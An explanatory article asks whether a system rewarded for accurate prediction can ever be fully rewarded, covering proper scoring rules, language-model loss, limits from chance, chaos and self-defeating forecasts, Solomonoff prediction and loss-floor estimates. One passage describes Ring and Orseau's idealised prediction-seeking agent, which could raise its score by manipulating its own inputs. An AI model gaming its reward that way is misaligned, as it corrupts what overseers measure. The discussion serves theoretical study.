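# Can a system rewarded for accurate prediction ever be fully rewarded?

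## What does it mean to reward a system for accurate prediction?

A predictor is a system that outputs a guess or a probability for something it has not yet observed, such as tomorrow's weather, the result of an election or the next word of a sentence. Many AI systems are predictors or started out as predictors. Developers first train large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Some research groups then train these models further to estimate the probabilities of news events. All of this training must score each prediction with a number. Engineers call this number a reward if training pushes it up and a loss if training pushes it down. The reward for a prediction is usually the loss with a minus sign.

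Because some events are random and predictors lack information, a system rewarded for accurate prediction will receive less than the maximum reward on many questions. Whether that is less than "full" reward depends on the reward formula, on how much the system can influence the events it predicts, and on what "full" means.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a score. For a yes-or-no event, x is the stated probability and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

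- Simple accuracy gives 1 point if the answer that the forecast favours turns out right, and 0 if it turns out wrong.
- The Brier score is (x − y)², the squared distance between the probability and the outcome. Lower is better.
- Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened: −ln x if the event happened, −ln(1 − x) if it did not. Lower is again better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

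The Brier score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which aimed to stop weather forecasters from gaming their scores. Brier observed that a forecaster who knows the scoring formula often finds it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. His original version adds up the squared errors over every category, so a rain-or-no-rain forecast scores between 0 and 2, double what the one-sided formula above gives. On the one-sided scale, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

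Log loss behaves much like the Brier score for probabilities in the middle of the range, but very differently near 0 and 1. The worst possible Brier score is 1, whereas log loss has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite loss, and one such forecast makes the whole average infinite. This happened to one of the four sets of solar-flare forecasts for 2016 and 2017 that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues compared in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023). The set, from the Korean space weather agency, had an average Brier score of 0.184, which ranked third of the four, but its average log loss was infinite.

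Now suppose that the probability of rain tomorrow really is 0.7 and that the forecaster knows it. If she says 0.7, her Brier score will be 0.09 should it rain and 0.49 should it stay dry. Weighting these by 0.7 and 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.21. The same calculation for other statements, and for the other two rules, gives this:

| Stated probability of rain | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss (nats) | Expected accuracy |
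|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.5 (half credit for a tie) |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.7 |

If the true probability is 0.7, forecasting 0.9 makes both the expected Brier score and the expected log loss worse, and so does moving the forecast towards 0.5. More generally, if the true probability is p, the expected Brier score for a forecast of x is p(1 − p) + (x − p)². The forecast doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when x equals p. Expected log loss, −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x), is also lowest only when x equals p.

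Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if no statement has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper. Simple accuracy is proper only in the weaker sense, as the last column of the table shows: 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 all favour rain, so they all earn the same score and the forecaster gains nothing by being honest. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), training that gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise aims only at accuracy, and the resulting model will probably be overconfident.

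Some plausible rules reward exaggeration. One such rule pays forecasters an amount equal to the probability they gave to whatever happened. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a forecaster who believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. On average, she earns 0.54 if she reports that belief and 0.7 if she claims to be certain of sun.

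Properness also rests on the assumption that the prediction has no influence on the event, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) stress in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A forecast of rain does not affect the weather, but stock markets do react to forecasts, and then a proper rule may no longer favour honesty.

### Where prediction earns reward

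Language-model training is by far the largest use of prediction as a training task. The text comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that comes next. This loss, called cross-entropy, is log loss with many possible outcomes instead of two. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the process to predicting what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole procedure that collects, filters and splits up text from the internet.

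*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites this loss as a reward. The model draws a token at random from its own probabilities. If the token matches the text, the reward is 1 divided by the probability the model had given it; otherwise the reward is zero. A matching token with a probability of 10% therefore earns 10, and one with a probability of 50% earns 2. Because larger rewards come up proportionally less often, the average reward is exactly 1 for good and bad models alike, so it can't show whether a model predicts well. Training still works because the model changes according to the direction in which each reward pushes it.

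The text is fixed before training begins, so no prediction can change which token comes next. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe this as the general structure of supervised learning, in which the correct answers are produced independently of the system's answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask for something stricter, which they call consequence-invariant training. It requires that the effects of a system's deployed outputs never influence how developers update the system or select its successors. Training on fixed text does not guarantee this, because those effects still influence development if a company keeps whichever model its users liked best or later trains the model on human approval.

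A model can learn to forecast real events from questions whose answers are already known. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight OpenAI model on 7,076 yes-or-no questions drawn from the news between July 2024 and January 2026. One question was whether the Trump administration would announce the suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The model received only articles published up to January 15, reasoned in writing, and gave a probability. A separate resolver, which never saw the forecast, determined the answer from later articles. The reward was minus the Brier score in one training run and minus the log loss in another. Three other runs each used a different proper scoring rule. The training method was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training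 makes those that earn higher rewards more likely.

This forecaster has no more influence over its score than the language model does, because the events were over before it made its training forecasts. This depends on the data and would change if the same system published live forecasts and then learned from the results. For example, Everitt and colleagues mention an online stock-price predictor whose correct answer is determined only after traders have acted on its prediction.

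Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* defines a prediction-seeking agent, an idealised system that earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input and 0 otherwise. The agent also chooses actions, picking those that maximise the number of correct predictions still to come. Because its actions partly determine what it observes, it can raise its score by predicting better or by bringing about inputs that are easier to predict. The formula scores correct predictions the same in both cases. No language model or news forecaster described above has this structure during training, and Ring and Orseau's agent is a mathematical object that no computer could run exactly.

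### Four senses of "fully rewarded"

In the plainest sense, a system is fully rewarded when it gets the best possible score, which is zero for both the Brier score and log loss. Brier defined perfect forecasting as giving 100% to the event that then occurs, so only predictions that are both certain and correct get the maximum reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) gives the example of rolling a six. The right probability is 1/6, but a forecaster who says 1/6 will not receive the maximum reward whatever the die shows, though someone who claimed to be sure can receive it on a lucky roll. Similarly, the rain forecaster's honest 0.7 gets a Brier score of 0.09 or 0.49, where lower is better, and never 0. A rival who announces certain rain every day scores 0 on seven days in ten and the worst possible 1 on the other three, so he averages 0.30 against her 0.21.

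Levy also considers grading the forecast against the true probability instead of the outcome. With a squared-error reward, the answer 1/6 then earns the full reward every time. This is easy to arrange for a die, but nobody knows the true probability for an election, so Levy uses prediction market prices as a stand-in.

Gneiting and Raftery have a separate term, the "maximally achievable utility", for the expected score of a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. The rain forecaster has already reached this ceiling, because no strategy open to her does better on average than 0.21, or 0.61 nats in log loss. Language models have such a ceiling too. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) splits the expected loss on a document into the mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the text, and the entropy of the text, which measures how inherently unpredictable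 the text is. Training can shrink the mismatch towards zero but cannot reduce the entropy, so even a model with exactly the right probabilities has a loss above zero.

The ceiling on a forecaster's expected accuracy depends on the information she has. Suppose a barometer would have let the rain forecaster divide her 70% days equally into 90% days and 50% days. Her best expected Brier score would then improve from 0.21 to 0.17. For a system that looks up its own evidence, the ceiling is therefore ambiguous. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to search news archives before it forecasts, distinguishes the best forecast given everything in the archive from the best forecast given what the model found.

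A system might also count as fully rewarded when no learning signal remains, so that training has stopped changing it. This can happen at the ceiling, but also well below it. In the method that Turtel and colleagues use, the model writes eight answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward with the average of the eight. A simpler example has just two answers, 0.7 and 0.9, on a day when the true chance of rain is 0.7. If it rains, the rewards are −0.09 and −0.01, and training favours 0.9. If it stays dry, they are −0.49 and −0.81, and training favours 0.7 by four times as much, which over many days more than makes up for the effect of the rainy ones. Single outcomes therefore keep changing the model even when its average forecast is right. But if all the answers in a group are identical, each reward equals the average and the signal is exactly zero, whether the answers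 are all 0.7 or all 0.2.

*Narrow Decision Models* describes another reward scheme, which separates the size of the reward from the quality of the forecast even more sharply. The model draws an answer from its own probabilities and receives 1 minus that answer's probability if it is right, or minus that probability if it is wrong. On average, this pushes the model in the same direction as the Brier score would. If the model gives rain a 70% probability and it rains on seven days in ten, the answer "rain" earns 0.3 on those seven days and loses 0.7 on the other three, which averages zero. The best attainable forecaster therefore has an average reward of zero under this scheme.

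Finally, "fully rewarded" may suggest that the agent has reached its goal and has no reason to go on. Ring and Orseau also define a goal-seeking agent, which can reach its goal at most once and then has nothing more to earn. Their prediction-seeking agent, by contrast, can earn another 1 for each new input it predicts correctly, even if its record so far is perfect.

The word "goal" may not fit a trained predictor at all. Everitt and colleagues call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction" once training has ended, because the system then runs with frozen parameters and receives no reward, though they think it can still be useful to predict its behaviour as if it were maximising the old reward. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats it as an open problem to infer from an agent's training what it will in effect pursue. Hubinger and colleagues list "an agent minimizing its cross-entropy loss" as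 one hypothesis about what a language model is inside. Another is a loose collection of heuristics, which could reach its attainable ceiling without having a goal to satisfy.

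## Why can prediction not be perfect?

A barometer improved the rain forecaster's best expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17, and more instruments would presumably improve it further. But for most of what people want to predict, she could not bring the score down to zero with any number of instruments or any size of computer. Some events may be random. Small measurement errors can grow until they ruin a forecast, no program can learn every pattern that programs can produce, and some events depend on the forecast itself. More data, more computing power and better measurement help a great deal with some of these obstacles and not at all with others.

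### Chance and missing information

Suppose a model predicts that a pupil will score 60 in an exam, and she scores 72. More complete and accurate records about her would have raised the prediction to 64. Also training the model on past results without marking errors would have raised it to 66. If the model had also captured the true relationship between pupils' records and their marks, it would have predicted 69, with the remaining 3 marks due to luck.

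In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) divide prediction error into error from measuring the inputs, error from measuring the outcome, error from the model, and chance, which they call aleatoric error. The outcome is f*(x) + ε, where x is every relevant fact measured perfectly, f* is the true relationship between those facts and the outcome, and ε is chance. They call f*(x) the predictive ceiling. It is a stricter standard than the attainable ceiling because it assumes that no relevant information is missing.

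A researcher who sees only the 60 and the 72 cannot tell how much of the gap is luck. Yan and Rahal infer that in open, changing systems, such as human societies, nobody can know that a predictor has reached the ceiling, because nobody knows what will become measurable. One of their examples is epigenetic data, which describe chemical changes that affect how genes work. Biologists have only recently been able to collect these data. According to a summary by the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, the Oxford institute where both work, their view is that we can never know whether predictions could improve unless they are already perfect.

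Yan and Rahal's argument is convincing about all the information that might ever exist, but it does not apply to a fixed set of inputs. Suppose a survey contains 1,000 pairs of people who gave identical answers, and in 300 of these pairs one person went on to have a child and the other did not. A model given only the survey answers must predict the same thing for both members of a pair. It will therefore be wrong about at least 300 of the 2,000 people, so its accuracy on them cannot exceed 85%, however much computing it uses. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine* (Rosenthal and Sabuncu, 2025) cites a ceiling of 93%, estimated from real data, for the predictability of people's movements under certain conditions. Someone who could also read people's calendars might well beat 93%. But training usually fixes what information a system gets, and the ceiling for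 those inputs then limits its reward.

Physics also gives some reason to think that part of the error can't be eliminated. According to standard quantum mechanics, no measurement can reveal in advance when a particular radioactive atom will decay. But few of the outcomes Yan and Rahal have in mind depend so directly on quantum events, and nobody can say how much of an exam or election result is due to chance in this strict sense.

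Even a perfect record would not prove that a predictor had reached the ceiling for good, since on average one person in 1,024 will call ten coin tosses correctly by luck. The decomposition also assumes that the outcome's statistical properties stay the same over time, and Yan and Rahal acknowledge that in the real world they may not. The ceiling can therefore move in an open system, and a model that reached it last year may be well below it now.

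More data and computing power reduce the part of the error that comes from the model. Rosenthal and Sabuncu point out that this brings a predictor up to the limit on its accuracy but not past it. Going past that limit requires new kinds of measurement, such as genetic profiles of the different cell populations within a tumour. Changing the question can also help. Yan and Rahal suggest that chance plays a smaller part in how someone will vote at the next election than in how they will vote three elections from now. If some of the error is due to chance in the strict sense, that part cannot be removed.

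### Chaos

Even in a world without chance, a forecaster must measure the present state, and no measurement is exact. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about twenty days, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Another twenty days would take another thousandfold improvement. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) points out that such improvements soon become impractical but that, in principle, they could extend the forecast without limit.

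There is a limit to how far ahead we can predict if small errors grow faster than large ones. Suppose an error takes two days to grow from half its maximum size to the maximum, one day to grow from a quarter to a half, half a day to grow from an eighth to a quarter, and so on. Any error, however small at the start, will then reach its maximum within four days, and better instruments cannot extend the forecast beyond that. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere works like this, with errors in the smallest movements of air spreading quickly to larger ones. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, though many people use the name more loosely for any kind of chaos.

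The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted is two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. More detailed models have since given limits of about 15 to 17 days for the middle latitudes and over 20 for the tropics. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) defends an estimate that a nearly perfect model and a tenth of today's error in the starting state would extend forecasts by at most five days. Two other meteorologists had questioned the method used to reach that estimate.

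Machine-learning weather models have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. They use about forty years of past weather to learn how the atmosphere changes from one time step to the next. Vonich and Hakim used one of them, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to look for better starting states. They repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and made a small change to the starting state, calculated to reduce the error. Over 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the ten-day error by an average of 86%. In 61 of these cases, computed with higher numerical precision, the forecasts kept useful skill for 27.5 days and statistically detectable skill for 33.

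None of these were forecasts in the ordinary sense, because the method needs to know the following weeks' weather to find the starting state. It also adjusts millions of numbers at once, so it can make up for faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the measurements. Vonich and Hakim checked this by giving the improved starting states to Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model with a different design. Pangu-Weather's error also fell, but its largest reduction was 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day.

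Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakens the case further. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day period. This reduced the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from adjusting the starting state. Fitting a separate correction for each day reduced it by 87%. If changing the model works about as well as changing the starting state, a good fit is weak evidence that the starting state has become more accurate. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer limit on the predictability of the atmosphere itself.

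Another reason for caution is that these models do not show the butterfly effect, in which small errors grow rapidly. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training data that leave out small and fast movements. They tested this on a simplified mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them well and showed no butterfly effect. A network trained on the full data did show the effect, and its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

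The same team found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version stayed skilful for 9.3 days. The hourly version showed something like the butterfly effect and stayed skilful for only 2.0 days, though some of that drop may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each with its own error. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that four newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, also reproduce the fast early growth of errors poorly. However, the study used only one starting date, and the clearest failure was in one model, NeuralGCM.

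A model in which small errors don't grow quickly is poorly suited to testing whether such growth limits real forecasts. However, Vonich and Hakim's first paper suggests that small-scale errors may hardly affect large-scale weather, in which case the models are missing little that matters. There isn't yet enough evidence to tell which interpretation is right. The estimate of how much data a forecaster needs has clearly changed. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an earlier calculation that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. It assumed the forecaster would search the records for a day resembling today, but neural networks turned out to learn far more efficiently.

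More data and computing power have improved weather forecasts, and better measurement would let them reach some days further ahead. Nobody knows whether there is a limit on how far ahead they can reach, whatever the improvements. Beyond whatever limit applies, a forecaster can still use long-run frequencies. If it rains on 30% of days at a given time of year, forecasting a 30% chance of rain gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, however far ahead the day is.

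### A sequence to defeat any predictor

Suppose the world is an endless sequence of zeros and ones that a computer program generates, with no chance or measurement error. The predictor is also a program. It receives every digit so far and guesses the next, with no limit on time or memory. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that for every such predictor, there is a sequence of this kind that it gets wrong at every step.

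The proof constructs the sequence one digit at a time, making each digit the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier digits. Since the predictor is a program, another program can run it and generate this sequence. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. For example, a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat is wrong about every digit of 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A better program could easily detect the alternation, but the same construction would then produce a different sequence, which the better program would get wrong every time.

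Stating probabilities instead of guesses does not avoid the problem. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalize inductive reasoning. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of Putnam's argument, in which the next digit is always one to which the predictor gave a probability of 50% or less. The predictor's log loss is then at least 0.69 nats at every step and its Brier score at least 0.25, so it never does better than someone who always says 50%. Yet a program generates the sequence, and anyone who had that program could predict every digit with no loss. Putnam concluded that no computable method can learn every computable pattern.

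Legg also shows that a predictor must be complex to be powerful. He measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program for it. The program for the sequence that defeats a predictor is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of a copy of the predictor and an instruction to write down the opposite of each prediction. If a predictor can learn every sequence whose program is at most a million bits long, the sequence that defeats it must need a longer program, so the predictor must be at least about a million bits long.

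A longer program would help the predictor, but more data and computing time would not, because the argument holds even if the predictor has unlimited amounts of both. For any length, Legg describes a slightly longer predictor that eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence that a program up to that length can produce. It runs all the candidate programs side by side and follows one that matches the digits so far. For a length of 100 bits, there could be more than 10³⁰ candidates. The predictor must also contain the exact number of candidates that produce digits for ever, and no general method can calculate that number.

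These are worst cases. A very simple predictor can learn some very complicated sequences. For example, if a sequence is a million random digits followed by zeros forever, a predictor that always guesses 0 makes mistakes only in the first million steps. The weather doesn't contain a copy of the forecaster's program, and there is no reason to expect it to do the opposite of what she predicts.

### Forecasts that reach what they forecast

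Some things react to forecasts, even without containing a copy of the predictor. For example, a lamp could have a switch that reads a predictor's screen, which shows whether the lamp will be on or off in a minute. If the screen shows "on", the switch turns the lamp off, and if it shows "off", the switch turns the lamp on. Even if the predictor has a complete wiring diagram and can work out exactly what the lamp will do after each message, its forecast will be wrong, because it can show only two messages and the switch makes either one false. More data, more computing power or better measurement would not change this.

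The forecast fails because it reaches the switch, not because the predictor knows too little about the lamp. The same predictor could show "on" and store the correct answer, "off", in a file that the switch cannot read. A yes-or-no forecast about this lamp cannot remain correct once it is announced, although a probability sometimes can, as a later section explains.

People can also make a prediction false by reacting to it. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes an example from a 1963 article by the philosopher Roger Buck. An agricultural economist foresees a glut of wheat and forecasts a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant other crops, so there is no glut, and the price may even rise a little. The economist might have been right if she had kept her forecast to herself. She could also have allowed for the farmers' reaction and announced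 a smaller fall, which fewer of them would have acted on. Harel does not think a forecaster can always avoid the problem like this, and concludes that such reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases.

Harel's definition covers only agents who come to believe a forecast and change their behaviour to get what they want, so the lamp would not count. But this distinction doesn't matter for the predictor's score. A simple switch can make even the most powerful computer's forecast wrong, as long as the switch receives the forecast in time to act on it.

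### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

However, if forecasts don't influence events and nothing happens by chance, an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964 would make only finitely many mistakes in any world that runs on a computer program.

In a simplified version, the predictor starts with every possible program and gives each one a prior weight, which is smaller for longer programs. A 100-bit program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and all the weights sum to at most 1. After each new digit, the predictor discards every program that got it wrong. It then guesses the next digit by choosing the one predicted by the remaining programs with the greater total weight.

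Hutter (2000) observes in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* that each error at least halves the remaining weight. When the predictor is wrong, it discards every program that made the same wrong guess, and those programs held at least half of the weight. After 100 errors, at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the weight is left. The program that generates the world is never wrong, so its weight always remains. If that weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the predictor can make no more than about 100 errors, even if the world goes on for ever, and every guess after the last error is right.

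The result also holds if the predictor, instead of guessing, gives each digit a probability equal to its share of the remaining weight. Sterkenburg shows that the predictor's total log loss can then exceed that of any program in the mixture by at most minus the logarithm of that program's weight. The true program has no loss, so if its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the predictor's total loss is at most about 69 nats, however long it runs. Over the first million predictions, the average loss is at most 0.00007 nats, and it approaches zero as predictions continue. Zero loss is the maximum score. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the same figure as an upper bound on the total probability that the predictor ever assigns to wrong digits.

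A hundred bits is only about a dozen letters of ordinary text. If the shortest program for the world were one megabyte long, the limit would be about eight million errors. The weights also depend on the programming language, so a program with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in one language could have a far smaller weight in another, but the number of errors is finite in every case.

In a world that contains chance, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities will keep making errors. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that Solomonoff's predictor does only slightly worse. Its extra errors grow roughly with the square root of the number that the informed predictor makes, so its accuracy approaches the best attainable. For example, if the program that computes the probabilities is 100 bits long and the informed predictor makes a million errors, Solomonoff's makes at most about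 12,000 more.

Even in a world without chance, the predictor would never know that it had made its last mistake. Suppose it has seen a billion ones in a row. A program that prints ones forever fits this perfectly, and so does a program that prints a trillion ones and then a zero. The second program is longer and has less weight, but the predictor cannot discard it until the trillion-and-first digit arrives. Even if the predictor learned that the true program's weight was 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and it had already made 60 errors, it could work out that at most 40 were left, but not when the next might come.

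No computer can run this predictor exactly. Some programs stop producing digits without ever finishing, and no general method can identify them all, so a computer can't work out exactly how much weight supports each digit. It can calculate a series of approximations that eventually settle on the right probability, but it can't tell how close it has come. To make a prediction by a given time, it has to stop at one of these approximations. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the whole system is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it again. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses this to object to the theory's defenders, who often answer worries about the choice of programming language by saying that all versions converge in the end, and worries about computability by saying that computers can approximate the ideal. The approximations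 lack the guarantee of convergence that the first answer relies on.

The guarantee also requires that the predictor's forecasts not affect the world it predicts. No program can compute Solomonoff's predictor, so a world that depended on its forecasts might not be computable either, and then the limit of 100 errors would not apply. Solomonoff's predictor would be wrong every time if it were connected to the lamp.

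## How close to the maximum do present systems come?

Every system that predicts ordinary text or news events falls short of the maximum score. The score shows only the total shortfall, not how much of it a better predictor could remove. Researchers have estimated that part for language models by comparing models of different sizes, and for event forecasts mostly by comparing AI systems with skilled people.

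### Irreducible and reducible loss

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 and a forecaster says 0.9. If it rains, her log loss is 0.11 nats, which is 0.25 lower than the 0.36 she would have had with an honest 0.7. If it stays dry, her loss is 2.30 instead of 1.20, or 1.10 higher. Over many such days, her loss averages 0.76, about 0.15 more than the honest forecast's 0.61.

The same split works for any forecast. Let p(y) be the true probability of an outcome y and q(y) the stated one. For each outcome,

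−ln q(y) = −ln p(y) + ln [p(y)/q(y)].

Averaging over the outcomes, with each weighted by its true probability, gives

expected log loss = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)].

The first sum is the entropy of the outcome. It is the irreducible loss, since it doesn't contain q and no forecast can change it. The second sum, the reducible loss, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the true ones. The divergence is minus the average of ln [q(y)/p(y)]. Since ln z is never more than z − 1, that average is at most Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the divergence can't be negative. It is zero only if the forecast gives every outcome its true probability.

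The "true probability" here means the probability given the predictor's information. If the honest forecaster doesn't have the barometer that splits the 70% days into 90% days and 50% days, all of her average loss of 0.61 is irreducible. If she has the barometer but ignores it, her loss is still 0.61, and 0.10 of that is reducible because using the barometer would lower her loss to 0.51.

Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both cases, because it rains on 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Good calibration therefore doesn't prove that a predictor has reached the attainable maximum. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) give the example of a language model that is perfectly calibrated but predicts badly, because it ignores the preceding text and always assigns each token a probability equal to its overall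 frequency.

They also looked for miscalibration in 45 public language models by adjusting the stated probabilities without looking at the text. No adjustment improved a model's log loss by as much as 0.34%. A better adjustment might help more, but it seems these models could improve far more by using the text better than by correcting their confidence.

### Estimating the floor for language models

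The reward is the negative of the loss, so the highest possible reward means the lowest possible loss. Researchers estimate this lowest loss by measuring the losses of increasingly large models and extrapolating the trend.

Suppose that three models have 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and losses of 0.72, 0.52 and 0.42. The first tenfold increase in size cut the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.10. If each further tenfold increase cuts the loss by half as much as the one before, the remaining cuts will be 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which add up to 0.10. The loss will therefore approach 0.32 but never go below it. The corresponding formula is L = E + A/N^η, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, E is the floor, A sets the size of the reducible loss above that floor, and η sets how quickly the reducible loss shrinks as N grows.

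This method is very sensitive to small errors. If the third model's loss were 0.41 instead of 0.42, the same arithmetic would give a floor of 0.28, and if it were 0.43, a floor of 0.36.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made such an estimate for English web pages collected in August 2026. They chose recent pages because a model trained on a page could partly reproduce it. They measured loss per byte (roughly one character in English) because models divide text into tokens differently. They fitted curves with a shared floor to five groups of models, ranging from about 70 million to 15 billion parameters.

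Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that a loss floor of 0.317 nats per byte fitted best, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. The fit alone allowed floors up to 0.352, but they capped the range at 0.334 because the open-weights model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already achieved that loss, the lowest they measured.

The table shows how much of each model's loss would be reducible if the floor were at the best estimate or at the bottom of the range.

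| Model | Measured loss (nats per byte) | Reducible share if the floor is 0.317 | Reducible share if the floor is 0.260 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 20% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.366 | 13% | 29% |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.353 | 10% | 26% |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 7% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 5% | 22% |

On the best estimate, about 95% of the best model's loss is irreducible. The top of the range for the floor, 0.334, is the model's own loss, so a floor that high would leave it no reducible loss. The comparison excludes closed models such as Claude and GPT, the strongest of which may well have lower losses.

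Even a 5% gap builds up over a passage. For a typical 100 characters of new text, a predictor at a floor of 0.317 would give the actual text about five times the probability that DeepSeek's model gives it, and a predictor at a floor of 0.260 would give it about 1,500 times the probability.

### Why the floor is a fit and not a measurement

Measuring the entropy of text directly requires finding many copies of the same context and counting what comes next. This works for contexts of two or three words, but a passage of a few hundred words almost never occurs twice. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) instead use the losses of trained models, and point out that a model's loss gives only an upper bound on the entropy. A better model can lower that bound.

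The bottom of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' range for the floor, 0.260, therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve. They tried different floors, refitted the rest of the curve each time, and kept the floors that fitted nearly as well as the best one. If progress follows a different curve beyond 15 billion parameters, the true floor could lie outside the range.

Measuring how much similar models disagree requires no curve, but it can greatly underestimate the gap. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues pooled the predictions of three models with 9.7 billion parameters each, trained from different random starting points. The models had an average loss of 0.446, and their pooled predictions had a loss of 0.435. Even if the floor is as high as 0.334, pooling removed only about a tenth of the reducible loss. The three models share most of their errors, so their agreement is poor evidence that they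 are near the floor.

The floor also depends on how much of the preceding text the model can see. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small models on two collections of text and found that the entropy of the next token falls steadily as the context gets longer. In simple children's stories, each doubling of the context removed about 20% of the entropy that a longer context could still remove, compared with about 17% in Wikipedia articles. They could measure this only over a few tens of tokens, and nobody knows whether the same rate holds for contexts of 100,000. The models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested saw at most 1,024 tokens, so a model also given other work by the same writer might have a floor below 0.317.

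### Could the floor be zero?

In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on computer code and fitted two curves to their losses. The Chinchilla law, a standard formula with a constant floor for irreducible loss and separate terms for model size and amount of data, put the floor at 0.219. The Farseer law, which lets larger models learn faster from each additional token, put it at less than a millionth. The Farseer law fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%, and was also more accurate on three larger training runs. The lowest loss in those three runs was 0.254, most of which is irreducible under the Chinchilla fit and almost none of which is under the Farseer fit.

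The better fit is some evidence for the lower floor, but that floor depends on extrapolating far beyond the models tested. The largest of the 117 models had 3.8 billion parameters. With the constants that Luo and colleagues report, the Farseer law implies that a model with a trillion parameters and unlimited data would have a loss of about 0.014.

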